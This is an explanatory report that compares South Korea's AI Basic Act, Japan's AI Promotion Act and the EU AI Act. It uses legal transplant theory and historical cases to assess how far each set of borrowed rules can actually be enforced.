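# Legal transplants of European AI rules into Korean and Japanese law

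## What is a legal transplant, and which laws are at issue?

South Korea and Japan passed their first general laws on artificial intelligence about five months apart, but the two laws have little in common. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the European Union's AI Act in setting special duties for AI in sensitive fields such as hiring and lending, adding safety duties for developers of very large models, and letting a ministry fine companies. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 commits the government to promoting the technology. It sets no such duties and contains no penalties.

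Choi writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that Korea was second only to the EU in enacting a comprehensive regulatory law on AI. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it with broad support from both main parties, during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. A Colorado state law is another possible model for the statute. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, describes the statute as following both that law and the EU AI Act.

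On 27 November 2026, a Japanese government panel outlined a bill to amend the country's 2025 AI law, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and would introduce penalties. The government has not yet submitted it to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

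| | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act (Korea) | AI Promotion Act (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 13 June 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 28 May 2025 |
| In force | 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages | 22 January 2026 | 4 June 2025 in part, 1 September 2025 in full |
| Regulator | The European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models; mainly national authorities for other systems | Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) | None; a headquarters under the Prime Minister coordinates policy |
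| Penalties | Yes, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Yes, up to 30 million won | No |

The Korean dates come from the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. For Japan, Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* gives the date of the parliamentary vote, and the OECD gives the dates the law took effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table*, which compares the three laws, converts Korea's maximum fine to about $21,000 and Europe's fixed maximum to about $36.5 million, roughly 1,700 times as much.

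### Transplants and the Brussels effect

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that moves from one legal system into another. The legal historian Alan Watson made the term famous. In *Legal Transplants* (1974), he attacked the assumption that a society's laws normally grow out of that society, and treated borrowing as the usual way law changes. Transplants vary in scale, as Mousourakis (2007) shows in *Conceptualizing Legal Change*. Many European countries adopted the Napoleonic Code, an entire body of private law, while several continental systems have taken a single device from English law, the trust, under which one person holds property for another's benefit.

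The term "legal transplant" describes only where a rule came from. Mousourakis warns that two countries can have nearly identical statutes but very different practice, because judges and officials interpret the words differently or because custom keeps people from bringing claims. Scholars disagree about when a borrowed rule becomes established. A legislature may also borrow only part of a rule, such as a duty without the fine that enforced it.

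Europe's influence on other countries' rules is known as the Brussels effect. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the idea in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*. She argues that the EU can spread its rules without treaties or other governments' cooperation because companies want access to its market. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) distinguishes two forms of the effect.

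The de facto Brussels effect occurs when a firm adopts an EU standard in order to sell in Europe, then applies it everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several. It doesn't require any change to laws outside Europe. Bradford's example is the "privacy by design" principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which increasingly leads firms to build products to the European standard for all markets.

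The de jure Brussels effect occurs when foreign governments enact EU-style rules. Korea's list of "high-impact" fields is a likely case. It includes hiring, loan screening and the assessment of school pupils, and the EU's list of "high-risk" uses covers employment, essential private services and education. The two forms often reinforce each other. Patrin (2021), reviewing Bradford's book, notes that multinationals already following EU rules often press other governments to adopt them. Cato Institute's *Brussels Effect* reports that American technology firms that had worried about the cost of the GDPR later lobbied Congress to make use of it.

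Only the de jure form of the Brussels Effect produces a legal transplant, and many transplants do not involve EU law. A Korean clause taken from Colorado law, for example, would be a transplant.

Bradford lists five conditions for the Brussels Effect: a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate it, the political will to write strict rules, targets that cannot move elsewhere (consumers rather than capital), and production that firms prefer not to divide between markets. The last condition matters most in her theory, and it applies to some AI rules more than others. A company can label AI-generated images in one country and not in another, but it trains a large model once for every market, so a rule about training is much harder to confine to Europe.

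The EU Act applies directly to Korean companies that sell in Europe, whatever Korean law contains. The EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models and punish breaches took effect in August 2026. A ZDNet Korea report from that month, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026), describes a view in Korean industry that this would have little added effect in Korea, since the country's own Act was already in force.

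### How the two countries layer their law

Korean law ranks the Constitution first, followed by Acts of the National Assembly, presidential decrees, ordinances of the Prime Minister and the ministries, and administrative rules written by agencies, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Korean Legislation System*. A lower instrument may not contradict the Act above it. The AI Basic Act is a *gibonbeop*, a statute that states principles and main duties and leaves much of the detail to lower instruments, including which models its safety rules cover. English versions translate *gibonbeop* as either "basic act", which is more literal, or "framework act", as in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

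The safety duty for large models runs through four of these layers:

- **Act.** Article 32 requires operators to submit the results of their risk assessment and mitigation to the science minister if the compute used in training exceeds a certain standard. It gives no number.
- **Enforcement decree.** This presidential decree supplies the number, 10^26 floating-point operations.
- **Ministerial notice.** The Safety Assurance Notice, from MSIT, adds the next level of detail.
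- **Guideline.** A further MSIT document turns the notice into methods, worked examples and forms, as the law firm Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains.

So the ministry can revise the forms by itself, but changing the threshold takes a new decree, and changing the duty takes a vote of the National Assembly. The bottom layers matter more than their rank suggests. Asia Business Daily's *The Importance of Administrative Rules for Substantive Rule of Law* points out that Korean administrative rules, the lowest layer, govern matters such as the safety warnings on hand sanitiser and how often schools must measure fine dust.

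The instruments made under Japan's AI statute differ from Korea's. They are set out in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the official English version of the statute. Under Article 18, a headquarters chaired by the Prime Minister drafts an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopts. The plan sets out what the government itself should do. Under Article 13, the government writes guidelines in line with international norms, and under Article 16 it studies cases in which AI infringed people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice. Article 28 allows cabinet orders, the closest equivalent to a Korean decree, only on matters concerning the headquarters. The cabinet therefore cannot use the Act to set a compute threshold for developers, as the Korean government did by decree.

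Japan's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993, trans. Japanese Law Translation) defines administrative guidance as advice, recommendations and similar acts by which an agency seeks some action from specified persons without using its power to bind them. Under Article 32, compliance is voluntary, and officials may not treat anyone worse for declining. Under Article 34, an official who cannot or will not use a licensing power may not hint at using it to make a company comply. The AI Promotion Act provides that businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, but it sets no penalty or other consequence for refusing.

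### Effort duties and corrective orders

Korean and Japanese statutes often impose effort duties, which are legal duties to try whose breach carries no sanction. The English versions usually mark them with "endeavor" or "make efforts". Japan's administrative procedure statute combines an effort duty with an ordinary one. Agencies must endeavor to set standard times for handling applications, and once they have set them, they must publish them. An agency that sets standard times but keeps them secret breaks the law, while one that never sets any arguably does not.

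A European rule and its Asian counterpart can differ in the same way. Under the EU Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*), public authorities that use high-risk AI systems, and anyone who uses them to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, must first assess how the system may affect fundamental rights. Korea, which may have borrowed this rule, provides for a similar assessment but does not make it mandatory. The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says operators of high-impact AI "must also make efforts" to carry one out, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes them as merely "encouraged" to.

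A corrective order is an authority's order to stop or repair a breach. Under some laws, a company is fined only if it disobeys the order, not for the breach itself. MSIT has this kind of power, and Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* refers to fines on companies that fail to comply with its suspension or corrective orders. Such a fine is an indirect penalty because it punishes disobedience rather than the unsafe conduct. Japan may adopt a similar rule. In *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported that a draft outline of 18 November limited penalties to companies that fail to report or to obey an order. Under such a rule, a developer pays no fine for releasing a dangerous model if it withdraws the model when ordered, whatever harm the model has already caused.

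### Why lawmakers count compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability. Legislators who want to regulate such models need a test that companies can apply themselves, ideally before release. Capability is hard to use for this because the results depend on which tests are run and how. Training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, meaning single additions or multiplications) used to train a model, is easier to use. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Korea's threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

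Baker Botts lists three approaches to the count in the Korean guidelines: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. For a standard language model, a common theoretical shortcut is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

so a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they really achieve, and the running time. Take 30,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of it. They cross the European line in about ten days and the Korean one in a little over three months. The two methods need not agree, and a regulator has to get the inputs to either of them from the developer.

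A high technical threshold is attractive because it exempts nearly everyone. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* stresses that Korea's thresholds cover only a very limited set of advanced models, and contrasts this with Europe, which it describes as regulating by use. The contrast is only partly right, because the EU regulates by both use and compute.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, criticises the Korean Act's "blunt regulatory triggers". The criticism has some merit for the compute threshold, because a developer with better training methods can reach the same capability while staying below it. The Act partly addresses this problem. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, lists two criteria alongside compute: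 use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

### Enforceable, symbolic, enforced

A provision is enforceable when an authority can establish a breach and impose a consequence on the party in breach. Otherwise it is symbolic, however stern its wording. "Must cooperate" in Japan's 2025 Act is symbolic, because the Act has no procedure for finding that a company did not cooperate and no consequence if it did not. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions a "name and shame" mechanism as the only sanction. The Act does not expressly provide for naming companies, though Article 16 lets the government "take other necessary measures" after it has studied a case. Companies may well follow symbolic rules because bad publicity can hurt them or because they expect stricter rules later, but their compliance is still voluntary.

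A rule can be binding without being enforced, as in Korea in 2026. The AI Basic Act imposes duties on companies and gives MSIT powers that include fines. But the ministry, which describes its approach as "minimum regulation", has announced a grace period of at least one year. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines during that period, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations.

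## When do borrowed laws work, according to transplant theory?

Korea's grace period leaves open whether the ministry will ever use its new powers. Comparative lawyers have similarly asked why some borrowed laws take hold while others go unused. Graziadei, in a survey for an Oxford handbook, notes that the subject became major only in the last three decades of the twentieth century and credits Alan Watson's *Legal Transplants* with singling it out. Much of the debate since the book appeared has involved arguing with Watson.

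### Copying is easy

Watson based his case on historical examples, from rules about goring oxen in the ancient Near East to Roman law in Scotland and English law in New Zealand. He repeatedly found lawmakers copying from societies quite unlike their own. He attributed this largely to lawyers' habit of arguing from authority, since a rule from a respected foreign system already has authority. He thought chance, nationalism and mistakes also played a part in the Scottish borrowings. Later, in *Legal History and a Common Law for Europe* (2001), he added that copying saves lawmakers the work of thinking, and that they tend to look at only a few foreign systems, suitable or not.

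This fits AI law fairly well, because an official drafting an AI statute in 2024 had few complete texts to copy from, and the EU's was by far the most detailed.

But most of Watson's evidence comes from private law, such as contract, property and compensation for damage. *Legal Irritants*, by the legal sociologist Teubner (1998), cites William Ewald's studies of the American Revolution, which roughly confirm Watson for private law but contradict him for public law, where political upheaval changed the rules directly. Safety duties backed by a ministry's orders and fines are public law. Watson also explains how rules spread but says much less about how well they work afterwards. He accepts that a rule changes when another country adopts it. Spamann, who traced how legal texts and ideas spread within families of legal systems, similarly argues that formal materials can travel without much effect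 on the substance of the receiving law. So Watson's theory can help explain why Korea's list of high-impact fields resembles the EU's list of high-risk ones, but it can't predict whether Korea will fine anyone under its law.

### Rules that depend on power

Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer, was more concerned with when lawmakers should expect trouble from borrowing than with how often they borrow. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Kahn-Freund (1974) placed laws on a scale of how easily they transfer. At one end are laws like a carburettor, which works in another car of the same type if a mechanic fits it properly. At the other are laws like a kidney, which the new body may reject. He put shipowners' liability near the carburettor end and rules on strikes and collective bargaining near the kidney end.

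Kahn-Freund placed a rule on the scale according to how closely it is bound up with the power structure of the country it came from. Montesquieu had listed climate, religion, trade and customs among the things that tie a law to its own people. Kahn-Freund thought most of these had lost their force between industrial countries, where people by then lived in the same kind of flats and watched the same kind of television, while politics mattered more than ever. By politics he meant the differences between dictatorships and democracies and between presidential and parliamentary government, but above all the role of organised interests such as unions, employers, churches and consumer groups. He thought a lawmaker should ask how far a foreign rule owes its existence to a balance of power that the home country doesn't share, and whether organised groups at home would accept it.

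Otto Kahn-Freund's main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which borrowed American rules on collective agreements, closed shops and bargaining units. An American collective agreement was normally a formal written contract for one plant. British agreements were stages in a nearly continuous bargaining process that relied on unwritten custom. The Act made written agreements legally binding unless the parties stated otherwise, which they almost always did. The Trades Union Congress told its member unions not to register under the Act, and Parliament repealed it in 1974.

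The Act's failure is weaker support for Kahn-Freund than it looks, because he gave his lecture in June 1973, when the Act was already in trouble. He was explaining a failure more than predicting one. But he did foresee which part would last. He argued that rules protecting individual workers transfer far more easily than rules about unions, and the Act's protection against unfair dismissal, partly German in origin, outlived the repeal.

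The dismissal rule also shows how a borrowed law can be weakened, which matters more for AI law than outright rejection does. A German court could order an employer to take back an unfairly dismissed worker, and an American court could do so if the employer had punished union activity. British workers could get only money, up to a maximum, because the drafters deferred to British lawyers' old doctrine that courts do not force anyone to continue an employment contract. Kahn-Freund calls this "dilution" because Parliament copied the duty but not the strong remedy. Korea's maximum fine is much lower than the EU's, which is the same kind of dilution, whatever the reasons for it.

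Kahn-Freund's scale, which runs from laws that transfer as easily as a carburettor to laws that risk rejection like a transplanted kidney, works for a modern AI statute only if it is applied clause by clause, because a single statute has parts all along it. A compute threshold is close to the carburettor end, since the arithmetic is the same in Seoul as in Brussels. A power to stop the release of a commercially important model is much closer to the kidney end, because its use depends on whether a minister can risk offending the developer and would have support for doing so.

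### Does a rule keep its meaning?

Pierre Legrand rejects the idea that laws can be transplanted. In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), Legrand argues that a rule consists of its words and the meaning its readers give them, which depends on their training, their history and assumptions they rarely notice. Lawyers in another country have other assumptions, so on this account only the words cross the border, and the receiving lawyers make a new rule out of them. In *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging* (1996), Legrand had similarly argued that common European rules had not brought English and continental legal thinking closer together.

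The highest courts of Britain and the United States gave the same meaning to a phrase that Britain had borrowed from American law, although the two countries have very different histories. Britain's Race Relations Act 1968 took the phrase "national origins" from the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1972 the House of Lords decided that Ealing council in London could restrict its housing list to British subjects, because nationality is different from national origin. In his lecture, Kahn-Freund took this as a sign that the words might mean something else in a country without America's long tradition of immigration. A few months later, however, the US Supreme Court read the American phrase the same way and let an employer refuse to hire non-citizens.

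Teubner adds that Legrand has little evidence for such a broad claim and does not adequately explain the many legal institutions that have moved between Western countries quickly and smoothly. Watson makes a more basic objection. If a change in meaning is enough to make a rule a different rule, he argues, then hardly any rule is the same for two groups of people, even within one country. A ban on possessing cocaine, for example, means different things to a small dealer, a recreational user and the police. He compares a borrowed law to a tomato seedling planted in a buyer's soil, where it may flourish or wither. Legrand would have to deny that it is the same plant. Watson concluded that he and Legrand were using the word "transplant" in different senses, which seems largely right.

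The part of Legrand's argument that still holds applies more to some clauses than to others. Officials have little room to reinterpret a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a great deal of room with Korea's vaguer criteria, such as "state-of-the-art technology". A Korean official may not read such words the way the European Commission reads its own.

### Borrowed rules as irritants

Teubner thinks the transplant metaphor is a mistake because it suggests that a foreign rule can only be accepted or rejected. He prefers "irritant" because the rule disturbs both the lawyers who receive it and the people whose business it regulates. Each group reacts in its own way, and the reactions change the rule and its surroundings together.

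Teubner's example is good faith, a term that a 1993 European directive made part of British consumer contract law. German judges and professors had spent most of the twentieth century building good faith into an elaborate system of duties to inform, to cooperate, and to renegotiate a contract when circumstances change. Teubner predicted that British judges would instead work from the facts of particular relationships, such as landlord and tenant, and that good faith would become a limit on abuse of power, with little of the German duty to cooperate.

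The reason is as much economic as legal. German business associations negotiate standards for whole industries, and German courts can build on those standards. British firms compete more and coordinate less. In a 1983 case about defective cabbage seed, the House of Lords counted it against the seller that the entire seed trade used the same clause to limit its liability. Under the German rules, it made no difference whether one firm or a whole association had written the terms.

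English law has since moved roughly as Teubner expected. *On a Clear Day, You Can See the Continent* (van Dunné, 2015) describes a "shrouded acceptance" of good faith. In *Yam Seng* the High Court found an implied duty of good faith in a distribution contract, while in *Mid Essex* the Court of Appeal overturned a High Court judgment that had given such a duty a wide scope. English judges now tend to find the duty only in long-term contracts that depend on trust. This is close to the piecemeal doctrine he described, but the leading cases concern deals between businesses, which the consumer directive did not cover, so the directive can't fully explain the change.

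The irritant idea is hard to prove wrong, because if a borrowed rule "unleashes" a series of unexpected events, almost any later event can count as confirmation. The distinction between loose and tight coupling is more useful. In loosely coupled fields, law comes into contact with the rest of society only occasionally, when a dispute reaches court, and a foreign rule is fairly easy to bring in. In tightly coupled fields, law is closely tied to people who make their own rules, such as industrial standard-setters, and a new statute achieves little unless they change too.

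Frontier AI safety law looks tightly coupled to testing practice. A law can require a developer to assess and reduce risks, but what counts as an adequate assessment in practice depends mostly on the tests that a handful of companies and public institutes run, few of them in Korea or Japan. A ministry that copies the duty will probably have to import the testing practice too, or accept whatever practice the developer already has.

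### Comparing 49 countries

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, compared 49 countries statistically, whereas the authors discussed above all picked their own examples. They wanted to explain "legality", meaning how effective a country's legal institutions are. They measured it as a weighted sum of five ratings: the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, the risk that a government will seize property, and the risk that it will go back on its contracts. The rule-of-law rating had the largest weight.

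They then sorted countries by how they had acquired their formal law. A few, such as England, France and Germany, had developed it at home, and the others had received it from abroad. They classed a recipient as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did. They classed the other recipients as unreceptive. The rival explanation at the time was that legal family matters most, meaning whether a country's law descends from English, French, German or Scandinavian models.

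How a country received foreign law mattered more than which legal family the law came from. Unreceptive countries had lower legality than countries that had developed their own law or received foreign law well. Because higher legality is associated with higher national income, Berkowitz and colleagues infer that a poor reception also indirectly holds back development. They call this the transplant effect.

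By these criteria, Japan looks receptive because its government studied French and German models for years in the late nineteenth century and reworked them before enacting its codes. Korea looks unreceptive because it got those codes from Japan under colonial rule.

There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this evidence to AI law. There is only one observation per country, and advantages that often accompany a receptive start, such as early wealth, could raise legality by themselves. The legality ratings date from the 1980s and 1990s and partly reflect the opinions of firms that advise investors. It is also hard to judge whether a country "adapted" a law a century ago without being influenced by how the country turned out. An average for a whole legal system can't explain why one borrowed rule works while another in the same code has no effect. Nor does a poor start determine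 how a legal system will develop. Korean courts have since sent several former presidents to prison, which few people would have predicted from the colonial codes.

### Laws adopted for show

Some lawmakers borrow laws without much intention of applying them. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this mechanism for organisations in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Schools, hospitals and firms set up the departments and procedures that outsiders expect, because meeting these expectations brings money and legitimacy. Following the procedures strictly would often interfere with the work, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave goals vague, avoid close inspection and trust staff to sort things out informally.

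Meyer later extended this idea to states. A legislature that wants trading partners to see a modern AI law can pass one without giving the regulator any inspectors. Baum describes something similar in company law in *Comparison of Law, Legal Transplants and International "Legal Fashion"*, where corporate governance codes became a "must have" and Japan was late to adopt them. It is hard to prove that a law was passed for show, because a serious law could also have vague duties and few inspections in its first year, before the regulator has hired anyone.

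In *The Recursivity of Law* (2007), Terence Halliday and Bruce Carruthers followed the reform of corporate bankruptcy law in China, Indonesia and South Korea, where international institutions pressed for new statutes around the time of the 1997 Asian financial crisis. Lawmaking continued after the statutes passed. Practice departed from the text, and people who disliked the result went back to the legislature, which started a new round. Halliday and Carruthers attribute these cycles to ambiguous wording, contradictions within the law, disagreements over what had gone wrong, and "actor mismatch", which occurs when the people who must apply a law or live under it had no part in writing it. Korea amended its insolvency statutes repeatedly after the crisis and merged them into a single act in 2005.

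Decoupling implies that the gap between text and practice lasts because everyone with influence is comfortable with it, while recursivity implies that the gap leads to the next amendment. Which one happens depends on whether the gap hurts someone lawmakers listen to. A transplant can also take a long time. *Long Legal Transplants* (McGinty 2022) counts twenty years of reform to Japan's rules on directors' pay as one transplant that is still under way.

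### Two American rules in Japanese company law

Japan has an example that lasted even longer. In 1950, under the American occupation, it rewrote the company law in its Commercial Code. According to *The Puzzling Divergence of Corporate Law*, the model was the Illinois Business Corporation Act of 1933. Two of the borrowed rules concerned the control of directors, and both went almost unused for decades.

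One borrowed rule was the duty of loyalty, which in American law forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's. According to *Re-examining Legal Transplants* (Kanda and Milhaupt, 2003), no Japanese court applied it separately for nearly forty years after its enactment. Directors already owed a duty of care under the Civil Code, which treats a director much like an agent who must manage someone else's business properly, and courts saw no need for a second duty. In 1970 the Supreme Court held that the loyalty clause merely spelled out the duty of care more clearly.

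Kanda and Milhaupt attribute the duty's long disuse to poor fit and lack of motive. It had little connection to existing legal doctrine and was little needed in an economy where banks, long-term employees and friendly corporate shareholders kept managers in check. The demand for it had come from the occupation and hardly at all from within Japan. Around the end of the 1980s, courts began citing the duty against directors who lured employees away to a rival business, a conflict that had become more common as companies' old ties with banks, employees and shareholders loosened. *Japanese, East Asian, and Transnational Fiduciary Orders* takes a longer view, in which East Asian countries each absorbed Western duties of this kind into older notions of loyalty in their own way. Both accounts can be true, since familiar language may have helped keep the clause on the statute book without leading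 to any cases.

The other import was the shareholder derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so the shareholder gains almost nothing directly. Shareholders filed fewer than twenty such suits between 1950 and 1990.

One obstacle to derivative suits in Japan was the filing fee, which rose with the amount claimed. When a shareholder of Nikko Securities sought 47 billion yen from the company's directors, the trial court set the fee at 235 million yen. The Tokyo High Court treated the value of the claim as impossible to calculate, since the plaintiff would not receive the money, and the fee fell to 8,200 yen, then about £40. A 1993 amendment wrote the flat fee into law. Fujita (2005), in *Transformation of the Management Liability Regime in Japan*, calls the revision an "unexpected shock". Courts had 84 derivative suits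 pending in 1993 and 286 at the end of 1999.

Cheap access alone may not make a borrowed rule work. West's *Why Shareholders Sue* (2001) found that most plaintiffs lost, few cases settled, and the settlements were small. West concluded that most of the suits were brought because lawyers had something to gain. Nakahigashi and Puchniak, using a larger dataset, dispute that explanation. They find that suits started to rise several years before the fee cut and that neither shareholders nor their lawyers made money from them afterwards. If so, many of the plaintiffs wanted something other than money. In Osaka, for example, a group of lawyers, academics and investors called the Shareholder Ombudsman used such suits to press companies to behave better.

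The timing suggests that the fee was not the only cause, but the fee still mattered. In 2000 the Osaka District Court ordered eleven current and former directors of Daiwa Bank to pay 775 million dollars, after a trader in New York had hidden enormous losses for years. At the rate in the Nikko case, filing a claim of that size would have cost nearly four million dollars, which an activist probably would not have paid. Anger over the scandals that followed the collapse of Japan's bubble economy motivated the plaintiffs, and the flat fee let them bring the largest claims.

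Kanda then examined how enforcement and the substance of company law affect each other. In Japan, enforcement seems to have shaped the substance. Directors' duties were already part of the law, but courts began to work out what they require, including what a bank's board must do to supervise its traders, only once plaintiffs were regularly bringing cases.

### The enforceability test

This material suggests six questions to ask about any borrowed rule. They are a working tool that no single author proposes as a set, and some have better support than others.

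| Question | Main support | The rule is in trouble if |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the trigger catch? | The 1971 Act in Kahn-Freund: unions and employers opted out of binding agreements | The parties it aims at can stay outside it |
| What counts as a breach? | Teubner on good faith; Kanda and Milhaupt on loyalty | No court or agency gives the duty a content of its own |
| Who can obtain the evidence? | The Daiwa Bank case | Only the regulated company has it and nobody can make the company hand it over |
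| What does a breach cost? | Kahn-Freund on diluted remedies; West on small settlements | Breaking the rule is cheaper than keeping it |
| Can the cost be imposed on a foreign provider? | Bradford on access to a large market; the Daiwa Bank case | The provider has nothing within the authority's reach |
| Who at home wants the rule enforced? | Kahn-Freund on organised interests; Halliday and Carruthers on actor mismatch | Nobody with the power to act has a reason to |

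Whether a rule is enforceable, in the sense given earlier, depends on the answers to the questions about the trigger, the breach, the evidence, the cost and the foreign provider. A rule that clearly fails on any one of them for a company is symbolic for that company, though it may still be enforceable against others. For example, a duty that is enforceable against a developer in Seoul may be symbolic for one in San Francisco.

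Demand at home helps predict whether anyone will actually use a usable borrowed rule. In the 1970s, Japan's derivative suit allowed courts to establish a breach and award damages, but almost nobody sued. Kahn-Freund's account of organised interests is the best guide to this demand, although *Why Legal Transplants?* criticises the transplant literature for generally examining power relations thinly and measuring too little.

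Transplant theory is least useful on questions of evidence. The classic authors mostly discuss disputes in which both parties know what happened, such as those between an employer and a dismissed worker or a landlord and a tenant. The Daiwa plaintiffs had a harder problem because the bank's losses were hidden in its own records in New York, but they could use a guilty plea that American prosecutors had already obtained from the bank. An AI regulator faces this problem in nearly every case, because the developer holds the training logs and test results, and the regulator can't count on a foreign prosecutor to act first.

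The theory offers nearly as little guidance on foreign companies, because its cases involve British unions and Japanese directors in their own countries. In the Daiwa case, American authorities were able to fine a Japanese bank 340 million dollars and expel it from the country because it had branches there and needed permission to run them. A company that serves its model over the internet from another continent may have no branch to close. An authority then has to find something else the company would mind losing, most obviously its customers in that country, and be willing to deprive those customers of the model.

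## What does the EU AI Act require, and how is it enforced?

Foreign AI developers would not want to lose access to the EU market of about 450 million people, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to take a general-purpose model off that market. Most of the AI Act, however, consists of product-safety rules that follow the pattern of existing EU law on toys, lifts and machinery. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, as chatbots became popular. A foreign legislature can copy either part without the other.

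### Bans, high-risk uses and labels

The Act sorts most AI by what people use it for. Article 5 bans a few practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 package of amendments (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), added bans on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans by building a system to generate such material, or by leaving out reasonable safeguards when such material is a foreseeable result.

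An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of its purpose. The first group covers safety components of products, such as medical devices and lifts, that EU law already requires an outside body to check before sale. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in the fields of biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. A provider whose system does only a narrow procedural task in one of these fields can treat it as not high-risk, but must document its reasons and register the system.

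Take a company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants. Before the sale it must:

- run a risk-management process and check its training data for errors and bias
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs
- tell employers how to use the system and how a person can overrule it
- reach a suitable level of accuracy and security
- assess the system's conformity with all this, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark found on toys and kettles, and enter the system in an EU database.

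The company does the conformity assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. After the sale, the company must monitor how the system performs, correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules, and report serious incidents to a national authority. The deadline is usually 15 days, but it is ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

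Article 50 sets transparency duties for systems that may carry little other risk. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, providers of generative systems must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. According to the European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling. This code is separate from the one for general-purpose models. The Act imposes almost no duties on AI that falls under none of these headings, such as a spam filter.

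### What applies in December 2026

The dates below follow *Article 113* of the Act as the Omnibus amended it.

| Rules | Apply from | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Bans on sexual images without consent and on child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes, though models already on sale at that date have until 2 August 2027 |
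| Commission's powers and fines over those models | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes; generators already on sale had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late establishment of national supervisory authorities. The Chinese business outlet Yicai, citing a European Parliament briefing, reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for AI supervision, a step due in August 2025.

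Korea's high-impact rules took effect nearly two years before Europe's high-risk duties will, so Korea has no European enforcement record to learn from yet. Some European systems may stay outside the duties even after 2027, because a system type lawfully on sale before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee any specific level. The new duty is close to the duties to make an effort that are common in Korean and Japanese law.

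### The rules for frontier models

The general-purpose chapter covers trained models, while the tiers above cover the products that companies build from them. A model counts as general-purpose if it shows significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.

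Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties also apply to providers outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Those providers must also appoint a representative in the EU, with an exception for some open-source models.

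The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to judge with suitable tools and benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them.

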